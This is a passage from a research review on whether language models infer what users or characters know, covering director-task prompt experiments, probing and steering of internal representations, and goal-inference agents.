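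| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | +11.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | +11.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | +46.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | +88.3 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | +77.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | +41.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 0.3 | not known | not tested |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | +16.9 | 2.5 |
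| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | −0.4 | 18.1 |

Six GPT models chose the hidden block more often when asked the visibility question, by 12 to 88 percentage points. Without the question, five of the six chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. The effect was largest for GPT-5.6 Terra, which moved the correct block in 91% of replies without the question and in 6% with it.

The models mostly answered the visibility question correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra listed exactly the right blocks in 733 of 800 replies, but in 663 of those it then chose the block it had just left off the list. The results from the version without the question contradict the conclusion that the model can't use what it knows about the director, although these replies alone would strongly support it.

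Guo and colleagues found that the visibility question had no effect on xAI's Grok 4.6 or Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely deployed model at the time, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies. They tested it only with the visibility question, so the change can't be calculated, but any harmful effect must have been very small.

Without the visibility question, GPT-5.6 Luna avoided the hidden block in 95% of replies but moved the right block in only 60%. In most of the other replies, it chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it, apparently applying "largest" to the numbers.

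### Ruling out other causes

To test whether any extra question might distract a model, Guo and colleagues asked five GPT models "How many blocks are on the table?" instead of the visibility question. This changed the rate of hidden-block choices by at most 5.4 points. On Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, it lowered the rate by 15.3 points.

The visibility question might also draw attention to the hidden block, much as telling people not to mention something can make them mention it. If so, it should raise hidden-block choices whatever the model is asked next. To test this, the researchers changed the second question to ask which number the director *means* by "the largest block". The visibility question then raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points, even in models where it had raised them by 49 to 88 points when the second question asked what they would move. The models answered the visibility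 question about equally well in both versions, so the request to move hadn't made them worse at working out what the director could see.

Confusion between a block's size and its number doesn't explain the effect either. In the 120 of 160 scenes where the hidden block didn't have the largest number, asking the visibility question still raised the rate at which models chose the hidden block by 12 to 87 points across the six GPT models.

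To test whether the effect came mainly from information about the director's view rather than from the question itself, Guo and colleagues replaced the question with a plain statement of which blocks the director could see. On the four models they tested this way, the question raised hidden-block choices by 28 to 87 points more than the statement did. The statement still raised them by 20.8 points on GPT-6 Sol, so information about the director's view can be harmful. In SimpleToM, by contrast, a reminder of what a character didn't know improved predictions considerably.

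On three GPT models, the question raised hidden-block choices by 19 to 63 points even when it came after the request to move, and by 28 to 95 points when it came in an earlier message of the same conversation. So a developer can't avoid the problem just by putting the question elsewhere in the conversation.

### How the question changes the reading of the request

Guo and colleagues propose that the visibility question changes how the model interprets the next question. After a question about the director's view, "Which number will *you* move?" can look like a request for something new, the model's own view. They compare this with a finding from survey research. When an interviewer introduces two questions together, one about a person's relationship and one about life as a whole, people tend to leave the relationship out of the second answer because they have already covered it.

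If this is right, small changes to the wording should shift the choices in predictable directions, and they did. "Which number does the director want you to move?" brings the director back into the question, and it cut hidden-block choices by 12 to 76 percentage points on the six GPT models. The largest drop was for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 91% to 15%. "Which number is on the block that you will move?" stresses the model's own action, and it raised hidden-block choices by 4 to 31 points on four of the six models.

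Some models still chose the hidden block with the better wording, GPT-5.6 Luna in 44% of replies and GPT-6 Luna in 63%. Either they still misinterpreted the wording or something else also contributed to the errors.

#### What the reasoning shows

Two of the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer-30B, return the reasoning they write before answering. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra classify 4,800 of these texts by the rule the model used to pick a block. Two people who didn't know the hypothesis classified a sample of 36. One agreed with GPT-6 Astra about the rule on all 36, and the other on 34.

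Qwen interpreted "the largest block" as the largest in its own view in 39% of its texts when it was asked the visibility question, compared with 12% when it was not. The change was larger among the texts in which it chose a hidden block.

| What Qwen's reasoning held about the hidden block it chose | Without the visibility question | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The director can see it | 114 | 16 |
| The director can't see it | 2 | 318 |
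| Not stated | 83 | 0 |
| All hidden-block choices, out of 800 replies | 199 | 334 |

Without the question, most of Qwen's errors came from thinking the director could see the block or never deciding whether she could. With the question, Qwen almost always worked out that she couldn't see it but then chose it anyway. The question therefore helped Qwen infer what the director could see but made its later steps worse, and the total shows only the harm.

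Muse Glimmer made a simpler mistake. With the visibility question, it chose the hidden block 163 times, and in 160 of those cases it had wrongly concluded that the director could see the block and acted on that conclusion.

This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. The GPT models with the largest effects also don't return their reasoning, so the rewordings support the explanation less directly for them.

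### Telling the model what the director knows

The model might also have a sensible reason for the wrong choice. The basic prompt doesn't rule out that the director knows about a block she can't currently see, like the colleague who asks for a stapler in a closed drawer.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea by asking the models which blocks the director *knows* are on the table, instead of which ones she can see. All six GPT models then chose the hidden block less often. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 92% to 6%, so its belief about what the director knows may explain many of its errors. But GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna still chose the hidden block in 36% to 47% of the replies in which they had just left it off the list of blocks she knew about, so a belief that she knew about it can't explain those choices.

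The researchers then added a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the blocks she can't see, and so refers only to blocks she can see. Without that sentence, the six GPT models had reported visibility correctly but still chosen a hidden block in 11% to 83% of replies. With it, such replies fell below 1% on every model tested. Asking the visibility question also no longer did noticeable harm. It changed the rate of hidden-block choices by between −0.9 and +3.0 points on the three models that received both versions.

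Both halves of the added sentence contribute to the improvement. When the prompt included only the half about what the director knows, GPT-5.6 Luna still gave a correct report but chose a hidden block in 16% of replies. With only the half about what her words refer to, GPT-6 Luna did so in 11%. GPT-6 Luna also improved by 13 points when the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence saying that a computer program drew the picture, so not all of that model's gains come from the meaning of the added words.

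Even with the full sentence, the six GPT models moved the correct block in only 53% to 96% of replies. In most of their errors, they moved the visible block with the largest digit, which means they misinterpreted "largest" rather than misjudging what the director could see.

The added sentence specifies which blocks the director's words can refer to, so the model has little left to work out about the director's perspective. This makes the task much like the version for people in which a rule tells them to ignore certain slots. A model that succeeds can follow the restriction but may not have thought of it without being told. When a user has an undisclosed gap in their knowledge, an assistant has to think of the restriction itself.

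### Why asking helped in one study and hurt in the other

Both studies tested GPT-5.5. With the visibility question, it moved the right block in 10 of 12 scenes (83%) in the earlier study and in 80% of replies in the later one. Without the question, it scored 0% in the earlier study and 93% in the later one. The two studies' results for GPT-5.5 are therefore similar with the question but very different without it.

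These starting points partly explain the reversal, since a score of zero can't fall and a score of 93% can't rise much. A full explanation would also have to account for why the plain request misled GPT-5.5 in every scene of one study and hardly ever in the other.

Guo and colleagues note that the earlier study used letters and colour words where theirs used digits, and that the scenes and prompt wording also differed. They say they can't tell from their data which difference determines the direction. When they reworded the request, changing a few words could move a model's choices by more than 70 points, so wording alone could be enough to determine it.

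Reasoning may also explain why the results differ. Zhang and colleagues describe their action prompt as a test without chain of thought, whereas every model in the later study could reason before answering. A model that can't reason first may not work out what the director sees unless the visibility question makes it write this down. A model that reasons anyway gains little from the question, which may then only lead it to misread the request.

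Qwen's reasoning fits this account. Qwen worked out the director's view in 751 of 800 reasoning texts without the visibility question and in all 800 with it, so the question could add little. But nobody has tested the account directly, by using the same scenes with and without the visibility question and with reasoning switched on and off. The earlier result also comes from only 12 scenes, although a change from 0 to 10 or 12 correct is too large to dismiss as chance.

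The visibility question helped several models in the study by Zhang and colleagues, as it might help people by serving as a reminder. In the later study by Guo and colleagues, seven models did worse after the question. That study tested only models, so it is unknown whether the question could mislead people in the same way.

### Failures of the model and effects of the prompt

Muse Glimmer's errors are attributable to the model itself, which misjudged what the director could see. It still chose the hidden block in 18% of replies when the prompt specified whom and what her words concerned, and in every one of those replies it wrongly listed the block as visible to her. Qwen's prompt did not ask what the director could see, but the 114 hidden-block choices it made because it wrongly treated the block as visible to her are also attributable to the model.

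The errors that Prunty and colleagues recorded also count against the models, because no visibility question misled them, the background instructions gave them reason to exclude hidden objects, and the text version removed most of the difficulty of seeing the grid. It is unclear whether these older models failed to infer what the director could see, or inferred it but did not use it.

The rise of 12 to 88 points, however, is an effect of the prompt, since the paired prompts differ only in whether they include the visibility question. A researcher who used only the version with that question would have blamed GPT-5.6 Terra for a failure that mostly disappears when the question is removed. This criticism does not apply to the unaided SimpleToM scores, because Gu and colleagues asked each question separately, or to the 12.0% that Zhang and colleagues found, because their action prompt contained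 no visibility question.

An effect caused by the prompt can still be harmful. Users and developers will ask assistants innocent questions before giving instructions, and those questions shouldn't change which file a dependable assistant deletes. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score and Grok 4.6's steady results show that a model can avoid this problem.

The zero scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues are the hardest to attribute to a cause. The controls show that at least five of the seven models that scored zero could see the blocks and follow the request, and no earlier question had interfered. But a model could still have taken "the largest block" to mean the largest on the table. GPT-5.5 scored 93% with other scenes and wording, so it doesn't lack the general ability to choose correctly. Adding the sentence about the director's knowledge to the original 12 scenes, without the visibility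 question, would help to identify the cause. If the models still chose the hidden block, ambiguity in the request could no longer explain their errors.

GPT-6 Luna's results are similarly hard to interpret, though on a smaller scale. In one run without the visibility question, it chose the hidden block in 40% of replies, compared with 6.5% when the prompt included the sentence about the director's knowledge. The model may have failed to draw an obvious conclusion, or it may have interpreted the basic prompt in a way the wording allowed. The first explanation is more plausible because most other models drew the conclusion from the same wording, but this doesn't prove it.

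The good scores in the paired-prompt study may not show that models reason about what the director knows. In the study's main scenes, the partition always hides the largest block, so a model could score as well by ignoring everything behind a partition. The comparison also used only one phrase, "the largest block", in one family of computer-drawn scenes, and no independent group appears to have repeated it.

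An experimenter could use the paired prompts in the folder test by running both versions of the test with and without the question "Which of these files does the user know about?" The runs without the question measure spontaneous use. If adding the question increases January deletions for the uninformed user, it has changed how the assistant reads the instruction, and a developer who had added it as a safety check would need to remove it or reword the request.

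## Measurements inside models of what a person knows

Guo and colleagues found that asking a model what the director could see sometimes changed which block it moved. Researchers therefore need a way to test, without asking the model, whether it has worked out what someone knows. They can do this with open models, whose weights anyone can download, by measuring and altering what the network computes as it processes a text.

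### Probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which later layers build on. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some feature from these activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives its general form as Wh + b, where h is the list of activations, and W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples. For a yes-or-no matter, such as whether the user knows about the January file, this becomes

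P(user knows) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. An experimenter would fit w and b on many conversations with users who had or hadn't seen the file, then try the probe on new ones. If it classifies those correctly, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The access record is in the prompt, so the model's activations very likely hold some trace of it. The model may still never use that information. For example, a probe might detect the user's ignorance perfectly even in an assistant that deletes January every time.

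Interventions test whether the model uses what it encodes about the user's knowledge. The experimenter changes the activations while the model is running and watches the output, a method that *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) compares to lesion studies in neuroscience. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a chosen strength N, to an activation h, giving h + Nv. Patching replaces some activations with those the same model produced for a different text. If steering towards "the user knows" switches the model's choice from March to January, and equally strong steering in a random direction doesn't, then the choice depends on something that lies along the first direction. But very strong steering can produce effects that play no part in the model's normal operation.

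### Estimates of a user's education

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used both methods on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chat model from Meta. They had language models write conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. For education, the probes sorted 4,500 conversations into three levels: some schooling, high school, and college or beyond.

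They trained two kinds of probe. Reading probes used the activations after an added line of the form "I think the [attribute] of this user is", while control probes used those at the end of the user's last message, without the added line. On 900 conversations not used in training, the reading probes identified the user's education correctly 96% of the time and the control probes 93%. The added line works rather like the visibility question, so the control probes' 93% is better evidence that the model estimates the user's education without being prompted.

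To test whether the model uses its representation of a user's education, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. For each question, they steered the model towards "college and beyond" for one answer and "some schooling" for another, then asked GPT-4 to tell which was which. GPT-4 was right on all 30 questions when they steered with the control probes' vectors, but on only 87% with the reading probes' vectors. The reading probe was therefore worse at changing the model's answers, even though it read education more accurately. Steering could also change factual claims. The chatbot had suggested direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it said there were no direct flights when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

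It is less clear what the probes detected. GPT-4 couldn't conclusively tell an imaginary user's education from a conversation that didn't state it, so the probes may have learned how a language model writes an uneducated character. Viegas (2024), who worked on the dashboard, raised a similar problem in a talk. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe predicts that the user is wealthy, but it may be capturing only an attribute of the words. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which suggests that the probes weren't just picking up the raw text. However, deeper layers could also hold an association between Rolls-Royces and wealth.

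#### Natural conversations

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. Across three open models, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on a mixture of real chats and adversarial prompts. Probes trained on that kind of mixture scored 0.70 to 0.72 on it. A probe that works on prompts with explicit cues can therefore miss most of what a model infers about ordinary users.

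Their own method starts by asking the model multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user, including education and how sophisticated the user's reasoning seems. It then fits two sets of numbers, A and B. A compresses the activations at the end of the conversation into a list of 128 numbers, v = Ah. B adds that list to the activations of a second copy of the model, which hasn't seen the conversation:

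h′ = h + Bv

The method adjusts A and B until the second copy answers the questions as the first one did. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering through B changed the model's answer about the chosen trait in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for steering with the uncompressed activations and 13% for random vectors. Steering through B also changed answers about other traits in 37% of cases, so making the model report a higher level of education for a user may also make it report a higher income.

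Holmov and colleagues measure the model's beliefs about the user, which may be false. Their method also depends on the model's answers, so it can't detect knowledge that the model has but doesn't report. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) addresses this by training a second model to answer questions about the first from its activations. These decoders identified user attributes accurately and revealed some things the first model didn't report, such as its use of a hint.

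Some of this hidden information does affect the responses users get. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared conversations with and without demographic cues in five models. An internal signal correlated with the resulting changes in recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal often reduced a cue's influence more than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics did. Evidently, a model told to disregard something about the user can still be influenced by it.

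### Expertise and particular facts

Education is a poor guide to what someone knows about a given subject. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) measures expertise more directly. It averages a model's activations over statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and again over statements like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". The expertise vector e is the first average minus the second. The score for any other text comes from projecting its final activations onto that vector:

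E = |h · e| / ‖e‖

The paper also reports causal evidence from steering. But both sets consist of explicit statements, and Holmov's results suggest that a direction found this way may miss expertise that a user shows without stating it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a related failure in probes that estimate a writer's language proficiency from an essay.

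A reliable estimate of expertise would resolve some ambiguous instructions. "Run the regression" probably means fitting a statistical model when an economist says it, and repeating a set of tests when a software tester does. The estimate wouldn't resolve the folder example, because a trainee who watched the colleague upload the January file would know about it when a professor of archival science might not. None of the 13 traits Holmov and colleagues measured covers whether a user has come across a particular file.

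### Scoring inferences against people's own ratings

Probing studies that use imaginary users, or the model's own answers, can't show whether a model is right about a real person. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, came closer by using seven years of one company's chat messages on Slack. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all available by October 2025, picked out skills and technical terms from the messages and judged whether each person knew them, might know them, or had given too little evidence to tell. The 27 participants then rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

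Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was closest, with an average error of 21 points. The Claude models were off by 27 or 28 points and the GPT models by about 33. These errors are large, since guessing 50 every time would have given an average error of 25 points if the participants' ratings had been spread evenly over the scale. The real ratings may have been spread unevenly, which could make guessing 50 more or less accurate, so the study doesn't show how much the models had learned about each person. Part of the error may come from fitting three levels of judgement to a scale of 0 to 100.

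Participants with very few messages tended to have large errors, but beyond that point more messages brought no systematic improvement. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of the chat was small talk or coordination that reveals little about expertise. In the folder example, too, one remark about "both reports" is more useful to an assistant than many messages of small talk.

Self-ratings are also an uncertain standard, because people misjudge what they know. The models' lowest category, insufficient evidence of knowledge, covers both having no evidence that the user has seen the January file and having evidence that they haven't, which an assistant has to distinguish.

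*KnowSim* (2026) models knowledge at a level closer to individual facts. It splits what a person must understand to follow an answer into information units, each taking two to four sentences to explain, and links the units that build on one another. It then tests assistants on simulated users who learn. Researchers can decide in advance what a simulated user knows and score the assistant against that, but simulated users may not show gaps in their knowledge the way people do.

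### Beliefs of characters in stories

Studies of story characters do deal with particular facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for characters' beliefs inside Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains. They then tested whether probes could tell from the activations of single attention heads whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

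Probes on many attention heads could detect whether the statement was true. On what Noor believed, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Yet when the model had to choose between two answers about a character's false belief, it was right only 33% of the time. The prompts weren't identical, but the model seems to mostly fail to use information that a probe can find.

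Steering the heads towards "Noor believes it" left the score at 30%. Steering along a direction that separated Noor's belief from the truth raised it to 66%, while random directions had no effect. Zhu and colleagues also tested each story in a version where the character saw the change, which gives the matched pair that SimpleToM lacks. Steering along the direction that separated belief from truth raised the share of stories in which Mistral got both versions right from 31% to 58%. On a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of steering raised false-belief scores from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%, because the model had mainly become more likely to assume that the character didn't know about the change.

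The gain was smaller on questions about what the character would do, where Mistral's score in the false-belief stories rose from 30% to 41%.

### How a model looks up a belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model gets from a story to an answer about a character's beliefs, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. A question follows about what one of them believes a container holds. Neither knows what the other did, so the answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown".

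The account rests on what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label and leaves one beside some information it may need later. The other copy goes to the place where the need arises. An attention head there matches the two copies and fetches the information. For a question about Carla and the cup, it works like this:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup the second container and coffee the second drink. The labels for characters and containers appear in layers 20 to 34 of the network's 80.
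2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" carries the labels for Carla and the cup along with its own label, "second drink". This ties the three together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their labels travel to the last token of the prompt. They match the labels stored at "coffee", and the model fetches the label "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
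4. The last token holds that label until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to fetch the word "coffee", in what they call the answer lookback.

They tested each step by patching. For the last step, they used a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. They copied the activations at the last token of that story's prompt into the model's run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the activations already held the word itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activations at those layers held only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. The answer "beer" is hard to explain unless the model uses such labels.

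#### When one character sees another act

Some stories add two sentences: "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." So Bob knows about the coffee even though he never touched the cup. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates another label, a visibility ID, at the sentence about who can see whom. In their account, one copy stays there and another goes to the tokens that follow, including the question. The model then matches the two copies and retrieves information about the character being watched.

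To test this, they took a story in which the character in the question could not see the other character, so the answer was "unknown". They patched in activations from a version in which the character could. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer to the right drink. Replacing those at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those two ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. This is what the proposal predicts, since changing only one copy of a label would prevent a match.

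The researchers are less sure what information the model brings forward. When they stopped the visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, the model's answers got worse, which suggests that it gets the watched character's label from those earlier sentences. They call this conclusion speculative.

#### What the lookbacks leave open

The patching shows that the model uses the stored labels to report a belief when asked. The prompt includes instructions to track each character's beliefs, a rule that beliefs come only from acting or observing, and guidance on when to answer "unknown". The patching doesn't show that the model would track anyone's beliefs without such instructions, or use those beliefs to interpret a request.

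The process may not require much theory of mind. In the stories without visibility sentences, the model can answer by looking up who filled what. The visibility lookback requires more than that, but the story states who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to infer it from evidence like an access record.

Prakash and colleagues found the same process in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and preliminary signs of it in the everyday stories that Zhu and colleagues used. They chose the three models they analysed because each answered more than 80% of questions correctly with and without visibility sentences, and they analysed only stories that the model got right. The results therefore explain successes better than failures. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they didn't analyse this way, fell from 72% to 31% when the stories included visibility sentences. With three characters,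 three containers and three drinks, even the chosen models couldn't consistently track who had seen whom. A shared folder with several colleagues and an access log could easily be more complicated.

### From a stored belief to an action

*Mechanist* (2026) studied a different failure, in which models confuse what is true with what someone believes. After reading that James believes a final is in Los Angeles, a model may give Los Angeles as the real location. When asked what James believes, it may instead give the location it has learned as fact. The study found separate attention heads for world knowledge and attributed belief in two families of open models, and confirmed their roles by disabling them. It then used a probe to classify each question as being about fact or belief, and strengthened the matching head. An instruction such as "Delete the oldest report" would be harder to classify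 because it doesn't mention a belief.

Games offer a closer test of whether a model's beliefs affect its actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) steered models' internal beliefs about how an opponent plays. In repeated games, this moved the model's strategy towards the one that fitted the new belief in about 70% of trials. The study describes the causal influence as weak, and finds that even making a belief more accurate did not reliably change play. The models may have failed to use their beliefs when choosing moves, which also seemed to happen in Riemer and colleagues' games. But the steering used the weights of probes that had performed weakly. Chen's reading probes and Zhu's first direction also show that a vector can detect something well but be poor at changing it. A weak effect from one vector is therefore limited evidence that a model does not use a belief.

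An experiment on ambiguous instructions should measure how the model interprets them. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) describes a way to do this for scalar words such as "some", which listeners often take to mean "not all". It gradually increases the steering strength and tracks how the model's interpretation changes. It doesn't vary what the speaker knows, but an experimenter could use the same technique to track the probabilities of "January" and "March".

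The two versions of the folder test would also suit patching. The experimenter would run the model on the version in which the user has read all three files, then copy the activations at the access record into the run in which the user has never come across January. If the model then chose January instead of March, with the instruction unchanged, it must be using the record to interpret "oldest". If the model chose January even without patching, a probe could help locate the failure. A probe that detected the user's ignorance throughout would point to a failure of consultation or application. One that found no trace of it would suggest, less conclusively, that the model never made the inference.

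None of these studies ran that experiment, which requires access to activations. The companies behind the GPT and Claude models don't generally give outside researchers that access. GPT-5.6 Terra listed the right blocks and then moved the wrong one, and outsiders can only investigate this error by comparing the model's answers under different prompts.

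## Assistants that must act on unclear instructions

An assistant at work usually has more information than a single written prompt provides. It can watch what the user does, examine its surroundings, ask questions and draw on earlier exchanges. Researchers study this with agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. Most of these agents have to find out something the user knows, such as the user's goal, whereas in the folder example the user is the one who lacks information.

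### Working out a goal from movements and words

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) sets a task called Instruction Inference in a grid of walls, locked doors, coloured keys and gems. A simulated user, the principal, wants one of the gems. The agent must work out which gem the principal wants, and how to help, from the principal's moves so far and an instruction. In one scenario, the principal stops beside a red door and says "Can you get the red key?" A yellow door further on also blocks the way to the gem, so the agent should bring a yellow key too.

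Eight of the 20 instructions are clear. Six are incomplete, meaning that they omit something the agent needs, and six are ambiguous, meaning that they have more than one plausible interpretation. The agent, Tomcat, ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma-3-27B, with two kinds of prompt:

- The *commonsense prompt* explains the game and goes through two solved scenarios. The 52 students who did the same task received almost the same information.
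- The *few-shot prompt* gives seven solved examples with the reasoning written out. It also adds rules, one of which tells the model to apply theory of mind to infer which gem the principal wants.

The table shows how often each identified the principal's goal and how often its plan had the right steps in the right order, in percent.

| | Goal, commonsense prompt | Goal, few-shot prompt | Plan, commonsense prompt | Plan, few-shot prompt |
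|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 85 | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Students | 80 | not tested | 71 | not tested |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 matched the students when given the few-shot prompt. But the students had only the information in the commonsense prompt, and with that prompt both models scored 20 to 30 points lower than the students at identifying the goal. The few-shot prompt changed both the examples and the rules, so the scores don't show which of them helped. The scores also combine results for clear and unclear instructions. GPT-4o's five-point lead over the students amounts to one of the 20 scenarios.

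Tomcat also had to label each instruction as clear or unclear. With the commonsense prompt, GPT-4o labelled all 20 instructions as unclear, so it caught the 12 unclear ones but mislabelled the eight clear ones. With the few-shot prompt, it still mislabelled five of the eight. An assistant that asked a question whenever it labelled an instruction as unclear would therefore ask about most of the clear ones too.

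Saad and colleagues did not vary what the principal knows, and in some scenarios the principal's knowledge would not change the right response. In one, the principal says "Give me a red key for this door?" when two red doors stand between them and the gem. The principal may have overlooked the second door or just not mentioned it, but needs two keys either way. An agent can get this right by working out what the goal requires, without considering what the principal knows.

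#### Computing the goal explicitly

Saad and colleagues adapted their grids from Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. That work introduced CLIPS, an assistant that calculates the probability of each goal instead of leaving the whole inference to a language model. CLIPS combines the user's movements and words using Bayes' rule:

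P(goal, plan | moves, words) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(moves | plan) × P(words | plan)

It does this in four steps.

1. CLIPS starts with every possible goal equally likely and works out a plan by which the user and the assistant could reach it together.
2. It computes how likely the user's moves would be under each plan, assuming that people usually but not always take efficient steps.
3. It picks out the important actions in each plan, such as handing over a particular red key. A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to ask for those actions in the words the user chose.
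4. It multiplies these probabilities together, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible.

If a user asks for "the red key" and there are three, the direction the user is walking can make it much more likely that they want a particular gem, and therefore need a particular key. CLIPS doesn't treat its own moves as evidence about the user's plan. If it did, an assistant that had been standing still could conclude that the user must want something that requires no help.

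On 30 grid problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, and 100 human raters gave it 0.67. CLIPS's average fell to 0.55 without the user's movements and to 0.31 without the user's words. GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, gave the true goal 0.29, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. GPT-4V received only the last frame of the animation that people saw, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that can follow the user's movements, or about current models.

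Zhi-Xuan and colleagues varied the user's goals, movements and words, but not the user's knowledge. CLIPS plans from the actual state of the world, as though the user knew it. In the folder example, it would treat the user as choosing among all three reports, and would delete the January one. To avoid this, it would have to base each plan on what the user believes is in the folder, and infer those beliefs as well as the goal. Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger's model already makes this kind of joint inference for simple shapes.

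CLIPS also cannot ask questions, an ability Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave to future work. It can sometimes help without asking by choosing an action that serves whichever goal the user has. When a user asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems the user is likely to want. An assistant that can't tell whether the user wants the March or the January file deleted has no such option, because deleting both would be wrong either way.

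### Looking, asking or taking the nearest object

Researchers at the University of Milan-Bicocca and their colleagues built director-task agents that can look around or ask questions before they act. *PerspAct* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, 2025) puts two agents in a simulated household. The director wants an object, such as a tie, and the matcher has to fetch the right one, though there may be two ties of different colours. Each agent can see only its own location and the places next to it. The matcher can move, open containers, question the director or take an object.

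Language models play both the director and the matcher, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the matcher. The basic matcher responds directly to its prompt, while another version, PerspAct, alternates between writing down its reasoning and acting. Each version attempted each of seven scenarios five times. Both were always right in the scenario where the director named the object explicitly. The table shows how often each took the right object first in the other six.

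| Scenario | What the matcher sees | What the director sees | Basic matcher | PerspAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Both objects | Target only | 100% | 100% |
| Near | Both, with the target closer | Both | 100% | 100% |
| Far | Both, with the wrong object closer | Both | 0% | 0% |
| Distractor | Wrong object only | Target only | 0% | 40% |
| Not That | Wrong object only | Both | 0% | 0% |
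| Hidden | Neither | Target | 100% | 100% |

Patania and colleagues report that exploration combined with explicit cues about perspective significantly improved accuracy. But PerspAct's only advantage in first choices came from two of the five attempts at one scenario. Near and Far are also more alike than their scores suggest, because in each the director sees both objects and could mean either, so the matcher should ask. A matcher that always takes the closest object that fits the request would score 100% in Near and 0% in Far, which is what both versions scored.

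The Perspective scenario is closest to the folder example, because the matcher can see an object that the director can't. The matcher asked the director one question there on average, so it may have relied on the answer to choose the object. A follow-up experiment in *Who Sees What?* (Annese, Patania and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence, because the matcher took the right object on its first step in every attempt at this scenario, without asking anything. It could evidently ignore an object hidden from the director, at least in this layout. The matcher's prompt in the first study also stated that the director "only knows what he sees from his location", and a similar sentence nearly eliminated the wrong choices in Guo and colleagues' director task.

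In Distractor and Not That, the matcher was the one missing information. It took the tie it could see instead of considering that the director might mean one it couldn't see. Patania and colleagues point out that this can be a reasonable guess when the only visible object fits the request.

Unlike the other interactive studies here, these scenarios vary what the director can see while keeping the request similar. But they also change the positions of the objects and the matcher, so a difference between two scenarios can't be attributed to the director's knowledge alone. A matched pair would use the Perspective layout and the same request in both versions, but let the director see the second object in only one. A matcher that used the director's knowledge should then ask which object is meant if the director can see both, and take the target otherwise.

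#### Learning from an optimal planner

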